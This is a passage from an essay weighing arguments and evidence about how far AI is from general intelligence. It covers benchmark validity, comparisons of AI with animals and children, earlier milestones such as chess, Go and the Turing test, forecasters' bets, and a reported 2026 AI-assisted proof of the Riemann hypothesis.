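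The commenter also said they would change their mind if models completed realistic software tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. A METR employee who reports this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* doesn't take the figure literally, because the test suite contains few very long tasks. Still, after seeing the score, the sceptic Cole Wyeth conceded a bet he had made against Kokotajlo on task lengths. He now considers a very early arrival more likely than not, though mostly for other reasons.

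A skeptic could still argue that METR's tasks aren't realistic, since they are tidier than most jobs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours' review of the year's evidence, still lists running a business among the things AI struggles with.

Better agency wouldn't change Benson-Tilsen's view much. He wouldn't be surprised if AI soon managed vending machines or drove cars reliably. Chess programs were already better than any human at searching for ways to reach a goal, and nobody thinks they were close to general intelligence.

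### Skill that data can buy

Chollet points out that a system can become more skilled at a task through training data alone, so its score can rise without any gain in general ability. For example, a program could store solved examples of a task and answer each new question by copying the answer to the most similar one. It would often be wrong with only a hundred examples, but with enough of them, almost every new question would closely resemble a stored one, and the program would score nearly 100%. Its method would not have improved, and it would fail as soon as the task changed.

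Chollet also gives his definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, in the form of an equation. Without its weights and averages, it is

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations differ from those the system has met. Priors are the knowledge its designers built in, and experience is what it has trained on. Suppose two systems both score 90% on tasks with a generalisation difficulty of 100, starting with priors of 10. One needed 10 units of experience and the other 990. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so on this measure the first is fifty times as intelligent, despite the identical score.

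Chollet's formula is hard to apply to a large language model because developers rarely disclose all their training data, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a question differs from everything in it. His argument therefore doesn't show that any particular model is unintelligent.

The distinction between skill and intelligence matters less under some definitions of AGI than others. A company that trains AI to do one job after another could eventually meet OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, without building anything Chollet would call very intelligent. How far this approach could go depends on how much valuable work is too new to have training data.

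### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy in people and machines, gave a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, on why benchmark scores overstate ability. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she mentions contamination and poor construct validity along with several less familiar problems.

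A model may answer a question it has never seen by piecing the answer together from similar ones in its training data, which the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. It may also use a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the test items that gives away the answer. Researchers often miss both because they report only accuracy. They seldom check whether a model gives the same answer twice, whether it can handle changes that wouldn't bother a person, or how it reached the answer.

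Tests designed for humans may also overstate what an AI system understands. A medical licensing exam may be a reasonable test of a doctor because people have limited memories and usually have to understand medicine to pass. A system that can store far more text may pass without that understanding.

#### The altered alphabet

In 2023, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on three of four analogy benchmarks and came close on the fourth. One benchmark used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

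Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models could still do this in an unfamiliar alphabet. In some problems they changed the order of the letters, and in others they replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. Suppose s and t swap places, so the alphabet runs p, q, r, t, s, u. If abc changes to abd, then pqrt should change to pqrs, because s now follows t. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer pqru.

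People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models that Lewis and Mitchell tested did substantially worse on the altered ones. The pattern was similar in most of their variations on number-grid and story problems. The models' original scores had therefore depended partly on familiar material. The altered alphabet may also have tested something besides analogy, since the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which could itself cause errors.

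GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model from 2026 would do. Such a model can write out the new alphabet and check each letter before it answers.

#### Puzzles for newer models

Mitchell's group has also tested more recent reasoning models, namely OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini. They used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles about basic ideas such as "inside" and "outside". The solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a transformed version, and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words.

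When the models produced the right grid, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version. People couldn't have used that rule because they saw the colours themselves.

If a model and a person each solved 80 of 100 puzzles, these rates imply that the model would have stated the intended rule for 56 of its 80 solved puzzles and the person for 72. That is a real difference, but the model's score would still mostly reflect the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. Accuracy can also understate a model's competence. When the models received the puzzles as images, they did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the grid wrong because they had misread its size.

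### What would change the sceptics' minds

Chollet has done more than most sceptics to make his view testable, by building the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure what he thinks ordinary benchmarks miss. Mitchell gives no threshold, but her case would be much weaker if new models handled altered problems as well as people do and stated the intended rules as often.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician with a reputation for scepticism about AI, bet at 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Yet in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* he says that models haven't really solved problems that require creativity. These views are compatible if he expects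 models to become creative before 2030, or if an excellent paper needs less creativity than he had assumed. In the second case, he would still need to revise that assumption.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that in the next few years language models probably won't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by themselves, or match the models of the time with 1/300 as much training data.

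The prediction about concepts is hard to judge. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that models have helped to solve some minor long-standing problems, but solving a problem isn't the same as inventing a useful concept. Benson-Tilsen also warns that the first examples of a capability are rarely its most general form. He could say this about the first new concepts too, though a steady supply of them would be much harder to dismiss.

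His prediction about data is the clearest. He later said that he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times less, and that the real comparison is with ten times as many books as a smart, well-read person has read by 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the limit is 2 billion words. A model that matched the best systems of 2025 after training on so little text would be strong evidence against him. But developers have little commercial reason to accept such a limit while they can get more data, so the prediction could hold for years because nobody seriously tries to build such a model.

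## Whether animals and children are the right yardstick

Benson-Tilsen compares AI systems with a well-read adult. Other researchers compare them with a squirrel, a cat or a child, and some conclude that AI still lacks most of what general intelligence requires. Some people who expect AGI soon use a similar comparison to argue the opposite, describing AI as a pupil who moves up several school years with each new model.

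### LeCun's cat

On 20 November 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied within hours. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. He added, "And let's not talk about cats" (NDTV, 2026).

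Some users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than humans. LeCun's standard for driving is also harsh, since many people won't drive in a blizzard. But his point is a sound answer to Musk, because a superintelligence should be better than people at nearly everything, so a few everyday failures are enough to refute the claim.

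The same failures are much weaker evidence that AGI is far away. A system could do most office work without being able to drive, and a robot may fail at a chore because of its hands rather than its intelligence. Driving is the better of LeCun's examples because a car's controls are simple, so the hard part is perceiving the road and deciding what to do.

LeCun has used cats to make this argument for years. In a 2024 interview, summarised in Bug's *Današnji AI modeli daleko su od rivalstva s inteligencijom mačaka*, he said that cats have a mental picture of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan. He thought current AI had none of these, and expected AI with human-level common sense to take decades. Mezha.Media's *Занепокоєння щодо екзистенційної загрози ШІ* (2024) reports his view that language models show only that one can manipulate language without being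 smart.

Two years later, parts of this list look out of date. Systems that complete huge software projects must be doing some reasoning and planning, unless those words mean something that only animals can do. LeCun's claims about the physical world and lasting memory are stronger. He also has a financial stake in the answer. His start-up AMI Labs raised about $1 billion on the view that large language models are a dead end, according to IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Says xAI Can't Compete with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

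### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he says of human intelligence, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there." He regards language as a thin layer on top.

On his account, an intelligent agent has four parts. A policy chooses what to do, and perception works out the agent's situation. A value function predicts how well things will go in the long run, and a model of the world predicts what each action will lead to. All four keep changing as the agent acts and sees what happens. In chess, for example, taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the move long before the game ends.

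Sutton thinks a squirrel, unlike a language model, learns from experience all its life. Developers train the model on text people wrote and then stop changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If someone says something unexpected to it, its weights stay the same. He also says the model has no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world.

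In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that even pupils, who are given the right answers at school, have to learn some things by trying. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell her which muscles to move to say it. Sutton adds that squirrels learn all about their world without school.

Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, and that a theory of intelligence ought to explain how people did both. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton agreed with this description of culture, but still called culture a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

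Patel's objection matters more for AGI than Sutton allows. Even if what humans add to animal intelligence is small, it accounts for nearly all the difference between what squirrels and people achieve, and most definitions of AGI concern achievements. Sutton also has no measure of how small the addition is. By 2026 he was willing to say that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, which is much more than a thin layer.

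Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience, and he thinks this goal is within reach.

### Moravec's billion years

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason for thinking that the squirrel's abilities are the difficult ones. People find walking and seeing easy and mathematics hard, while the reverse has been true for computers. Moravec argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for about a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People are therefore superb at perceiving and moving without noticing it, while abstract thought seems difficult only because they haven't mastered it.

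If Moravec was right, a machine that beats people at mathematics has beaten them where they are weakest. His explanation fits current AI very well, since AI systems can produce impressive proofs while robots are still clumsy. Someone who accepts it should expect high scores in mathematics whether AGI is near or far, so even an outstanding proof should hardly change their view of how near it is.

Moravec himself predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would match people within forty years, in perception as well as reasoning. That would be by 2028, about as early as many of today's boldest forecasts. But his 1985 essay *Robots That Rove* predicts that intelligent robots will need to be more like animals and people than he used to think, and will even show recognisable emotions.

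### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, doubts that animals are the right model for AI. His main example is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth. It can't have learned this by trial and error, because random muscle twitches wouldn't teach it to run that quickly. Evolution must have built most of the skill into its brain. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) therefore thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest is fine adjustment of something powerful that was there from the start.

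AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text, which gives it a starting point for reinforcement learning. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He compares the resulting model to a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written down, with no body and no animal past.

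Sutton could answer with the history of Go programs. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and AlphaZero beat it without seeing any. Starting from human knowledge may likewise hold language models back. Karpathy replies that Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules, so success there doesn't show that a machine could learn about the real world from nothing.

Patel raised a better objection in his later interview with Andrej Karpathy. He pointed out that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore supply something closer to a method of learning than to knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed. He said pretraining fills the network with facts and also gives it general methods for solving problems, and that the facts may be getting in the way. He would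 like researchers to remove most of the facts and keep the methods.

Different origins also produce different patterns of ability. Karpathy notes in *The space of minds* that an animal can die from failing at any of the many kinds of problem it faces, so evolution pushes it towards competence at all of them. A language model doesn't die if it can't count the r's in "strawberry", and its developers select it for solving the problems they train it on and for pleasing users. Its abilities are therefore uneven, far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

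An animal that can find its way home across unfamiliar country can probably also recognise food and avoid predators, because it would not have survived otherwise. A language model's success at one task gives no such assurance about its other abilities, so there is good reason to distrust inferences from one of its abilities to another.

Karpathy suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals as aeroplanes are to birds. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird, but they can't land on a branch or find their own fuel, so whether they count as better at flying depends on the task. Similarly, a squirrel is a reasonable yardstick for a system meant to look after itself, but a poor one for a system meant to write software.

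He doesn't think the difference has to be permanent. Developers could make models more animal-like by giving them curiosity, play, competition with copies of themselves, or a culture in which models write books for one another. But he thinks models may also become less like animals over time and still change the world.

### Do animal abilities have to come first?

Sutton, LeCun and Moravec supply most of the material for an argument that AGI is far away, although only LeCun would accept the conclusion:

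1. Evolution produced perception, movement and learning from experience long before it produced language and abstract reasoning.
2. The later abilities depend on the earlier ones, so a machine needs the earlier ones to be generally intelligent.
3. The earlier abilities took evolution far longer, so they are most of the work.
4. Current AI systems mostly lack them.
5. Therefore, AI systems are far from general intelligence, however well they do on tests of language and reasoning.

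Abilities did evolve in this order, but that doesn't show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Animals swam long before any flew, yet nobody had to build a swimming machine before building an aeroplane. Engineers can choose a different starting point, whereas evolution can only modify existing creatures, so everything new in an animal builds on something old.

Showing that reasoning depends on animal abilities requires showing that it fails without them. Pocket calculators are a small but clear counterexample, since they calculate without any of those abilities. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compares human calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, visible only when people calm the water by concentrating hard. He says ripples are much easier to make in a shallow pan. He had earlier written that abstract thought works only because so much older knowledge supports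 it. That may be true of people, but on his later account a machine can calculate well without that knowledge.

Calculation is narrow, and a defender of the argument could say that broader reasoning is different. Language models do reason about many subjects, but they learned from text by people who have bodies and have spent their lives acting in the world. Sutton similarly says that language models imitate beings who have a model of the world. So animal abilities may have been necessary, but in the people who wrote the text rather than in the machine. If so, the machine doesn't need to develop them itself, at least until it encounters something nobody has written about.

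The premise that the time evolution spent on an ability measures its difficulty is no stronger. If it were true, abstract thought, which took a hundred thousand years out of a billion, would be only 0.01% of the work of building a mind. That is hard to believe after the decades of effort that went into getting computers to do it.

Evolution can also be slow for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Patel relays a suggestion from the writers Gwern and Carl Shulman that birds have an efficient kind of brain but can't enlarge it much, because a heavier bird couldn't fly. On this view, humans were lucky that the benefits of a bigger brain outweighed its drawbacks for them. Karpathy notes that ravens are very clever although their brains are quite different from ours, a slight hint that intelligence evolved more than once and so may be easier to reach than it looks. Patel also thinks the basic way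 animals learn may be simple, because he believes it evolved soon after the first complex animals appeared. If so, the animal part of intelligence could be quick to build.

The animal abilities might even come after AGI. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants. In that case, Sutton would still have been right about the best design for a mind, but AGI wouldn't have required it.

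### What autonomy may need

The animals-first side can give up its claim about reasoning and still have a good argument about autonomy. Sutton often points out that a squirrel can always get into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles the feeder's owner puts in the way. The squirrel has a goal, and when one attempt fails, it notices and tries something else. This is autonomy on a small scale, and a system could score 100% on every reasoning benchmark without having it.

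This argument rests on what Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, not on the order in which abilities evolved. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds, so nobody can teach a system in advance everything it will need. For example, a new employee spends months learning what one client likes and how one office works, which neither her education nor a model's training data would cover.

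Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A system with fixed weights can't rebuild a basic skill this way when an assumption it has always relied on stops being true.

The squirrel's ability to leap between branches is irrelevant unless AGI has to do physical work. But learning from the results of one's own actions matters for any job that takes months and changes along the way, including jobs done entirely on a computer.

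Defenders of language models say the models already do some of this. Patel notes that a model working on a mathematics problem often detects that its approach is wrong and starts again. Karpathy adds that models can keep written notes from one session to the next. Such notes can easily record that a client hates long emails, but it's less clear that they could replace the judgement a person has after a year in a job, which she often couldn't write down.

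Changing the weights would be closer to what animals do, but when developers update a network on a single new example, they tend to damage what it has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by updating one of its models on data from many users at once, according to Javed. But that doesn't let one person teach the model something specific to her own work.

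Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In his remedy, the system would learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and leaves most nearly untouched. It would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the system's initial randomness, which makes it harder for the system to learn anything new. Sutton hopes to have a much better version working within a couple of years, but Javed thinks companies would have to train new models from scratch to use it.

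An ability that every mammal has and AI lacks could still arrive soon. Karpathy, who also counts continual learning among the main gaps, thinks it will take about a decade to fix everything that keeps AI agents from working like employees. He says this estimate is an intuition from some 15 years in the field.

### The schoolchild ladder

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison with children in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. He attributed the progress to more computing power, better algorithms and better ways of using the models. He expected these to produce a similar jump in the four years to 2027, resulting in something like an expert who could do the work of an AI researcher. He admitted that the comparison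 was imperfect but thought it was informative.

Moravec had drawn a similar ladder with animals. In *The Universal Robot*, he compared machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power would bring robots to the level of reptiles. In a popular later version, the rungs are a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human, and the last two are so close together that an AI that reached the chimpanzee's level would surpass ours almost at once.

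A ladder like this supports predictions only if machines acquire abilities in the same order as people or animals do. A machine that can do what a high-schooler does would then also be able to do what an eight-year-old does. Psychologists call a set of abilities a Guttman scale if anyone who has a harder ability also has all the easier ones. With $n$ abilities there are $2^n$ combinations, and only $n+1$ of them fit the scale. For ten abilities that is 11 combinations out of 1,024, so a ladder is a very strong claim about how abilities go together.

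A ladder of ability describes children fairly well but not AI, because the same model can belong near the top for some abilities and near the bottom for others. In late 2025 Karpathy said that models could pass PhD-level quizzes but still seemed to him like kindergarten or elementary-school pupils. He called them "savant kids", with perfect memories and little idea of what they were doing.

The ladder works better within a single subject. Language models went from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems, the same order in which children learn mathematics. In this subject, the harder skills do depend on the easier ones. A forecaster who used the ladder in 2024 to predict scores on academic tests would have done well.

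Aschenbrenner's forecast needs more than this. A good researcher knows more than a high-schooler, and can also run a project for months, remember what went wrong last time and tell when to abandon an idea. People pick up many of these skills as they grow up and start working, so a person's exam results are a rough guide to whether they have them. Exam results are a worse guide for models because AI labs build training tasks close to the benchmarks, as Karpathy says in a review that hsu.cy (2025) quotes.

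Rejecting the idea that AI must develop in fixed stages doesn't make AGI more distant, though. If machines don't have to gain abilities in the order children do, they don't have to match animals before they match people either. LeCun's demand that AI first match a cat therefore has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI to a schoolchild. AI might do most of the work of an office, or of an AI lab, before any robot can do what a cat does.

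## What passing earlier milestones turned out to show

Experts before Musk also saw single achievements as signs of general intelligence. They made such claims about chess, Go, the Winograd schemas and the Turing test long before machines mastered them, so those claims can now be checked against what happened.

### Four milestones

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess,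 and scored them with rules its engineers had developed with grandmasters' help. Searching ahead works in other games, but Deep Blue's scoring rules were useless outside chess.

Go has far too many possible moves for this approach. After Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best Go players. The article added that such a win would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. In 2016, 19 years after Kasparov's defeat, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, using neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves. This method was more general than Deep Blue's. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi, and DeepMind later adapted it to prove theorems. In all these domains, a program can practise millions of times and find out for certain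 whether it has succeeded.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas in 2011 as a better test of machine intelligence than conversation. In a typical schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the system has to work out what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque and his colleagues thought that a system would need to reason about the world to answer such questions reliably. By 2019, language models that had trained on large amounts of text and then on many similar questions scored over 90%. Some schemas had turned out to be easier than intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, a system can choose the lions just because the word "predators" is associated with them. Two of the researchers who proposed the challenge with Levesque later co-wrote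 *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by then people would talk of machines thinking without being contradicted. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then chose which one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character, but 36% when it wasn't. According to Scientific American, the result got little news coverage.

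All four claims about what these tasks require were wrong, or at least much too strong. Hofstadter has since argued that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition, to keep humans special. That may be part of the explanation, but Deep Blue also showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

The record of passed milestones is much weaker evidence of how far away AGI is. Until AGI exists, every milestone will have been passed without it, whether it is one year away or a hundred. The methods also became more general over time. GPT-4.5's breadth was better evidence of progress towards general intelligence than its Turing test result.

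### A bet against short timelines

Sceptics have made errors too. In April 2022, a forum post claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, where they listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 2030. Two people accepted.

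Barnett later reviewed each prediction:

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | The trend already pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend in computing power would easily get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
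| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | This was probably easier than people had said |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at about human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had misjudged what human-level driving looks like |

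MATH scores soon jumped, so Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 deadline. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both more than two years before the first deadline.

The bet was a poor test of the claim that had provoked it. Under the 2030 terms, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $1,000 to win $3,000, so the bet was worth making even if they thought they had a 70% chance of losing. One critic pointed out that someone could agree with the forum post and still sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett also thought AI would pass these benchmarks well before it reached AGI. He saw success on them as only weak evidence that AGI was near, although failure would have been good evidence that it was far away.

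One commenter told Barnett that, since he had lost the bet, he should accept the original claim of three to seven years. Barnett disagreed. Over about two years he had moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from around 2070 to 2047, and he still thought regulation or war might delay it. That was a reasonable response to the bet. But he discovered how easy most of the tests were only after making the bet, and he admitted that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have noticed.

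### Why forecasts of scores were too low

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH in June 2022. They predicted about 13%, and the best score was 50%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, about progress by 2025. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI achieved one in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the MATH and MMLU scores that AI reached.

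People who overestimate what a task requires will expect machines to master it late, and will read too much into it when they do. Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go fits this pattern, and so do Barnett's predictions about MATH. These errors are therefore weaker evidence that AGI will come early than they first seem. If machines mastered MATH early because it was easier than people thought, their success doesn't bring AGI closer by the same number of years.

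Still, a sceptic who has been repeatedly surprised in the same direction should be less confident about the next forecast. Optimists also have a bad record. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasters have few resolved forecasts to check their judgement against. Benchmark forecasts can be checked, but predicting benchmark results is a different skill from predicting AGI.

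### Why a forecast date can move later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, benchmark scores rose quickly while the best-known public forecast of general AI moved later. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. It had moved to 23 June 2028 by June 2026 and to 23 August 2028 by late July.

Much of the explanation is that time passed. In August 2025 forecasters saw a 25% chance of such a system by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. By late June 2026, roughly a third of their probability lay on dates that had already passed. Without that third, the median of their forecast falls in the first half of 2029. This is a rough interpolation between three published points, and the group of forecasters changes over time. But the actual median in June 2026 was earlier than that, so the year's news seems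 to have made forecasters expect such a system sooner than their August 2025 forecast implied.

The date also depends on the question's wording, which requires a single system to pass a Turing test, answer Winograd schemas, do well on school mathematics and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. One trader in a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it happening because of the game and the single-system requirement. AI companies have little commercial reason to demonstrate this odd combination, so the date could move later even while the models improve at everything else.

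Some forecasters became more sceptical. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert, said others had also moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI performance was. He expects real-world inertia to delay large social changes too.

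In November, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving them earlier but thinks many forecasters were making a change they should have made sooner, since AI companies had been describing similar speedups for months. Unlike Kokotajlo's group, he still thinks AI probably won't be able to automate all AI research in 2027, though he puts the chance not far below 50%.

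### The mathematics of 2026

The same month brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, after half a year of increasingly impressive results. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known geometry conjecture of Erdős. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October, it released hundreds more results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls these the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

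The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Few people expected a proof in 2026. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Just before the proof was announced, Metaculus forecasters expected one in 2035, and about five weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested perhaps 2050, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

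#### Who checked the proof

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

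They relied on four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound.

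Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the code and knew of at least three other successful checks. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. But the communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the broader version that Alpöge says he has also proved.

In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight. The proof is no less of a feat for the system that helped to find it, though they may be right about the purpose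 of mathematics.

#### What it implies about generality

The lack of understanding makes it harder to tell how new the ideas are. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof probably needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he is right and Claude supplied the crucial idea, that would be strong evidence against the view that models only recombine what they have read.

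Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He says he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him, and "far outpaced" him near the end. But he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The October results may settle the matter sooner, because they include a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis that human experts have already examined in detail, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

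The proof is weak evidence of autonomy. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, one of the world's best young mathematicians chose the problem and steered the work for about six weeks. The proof is also a single success, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar attempts failed.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calls the proof the peak of intellectual achievement. He draws the much bolder conclusion that AI no longer lacks the raw intelligence for other fields, only their specific knowledge and context (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Newell, Shaw and Simon reasoned similarly about chess. Wang's argument holds only if what is hardest for people is also hardest for machines, which chess showed to be false. The specific knowledge and context may also be most of what AI still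 needs.

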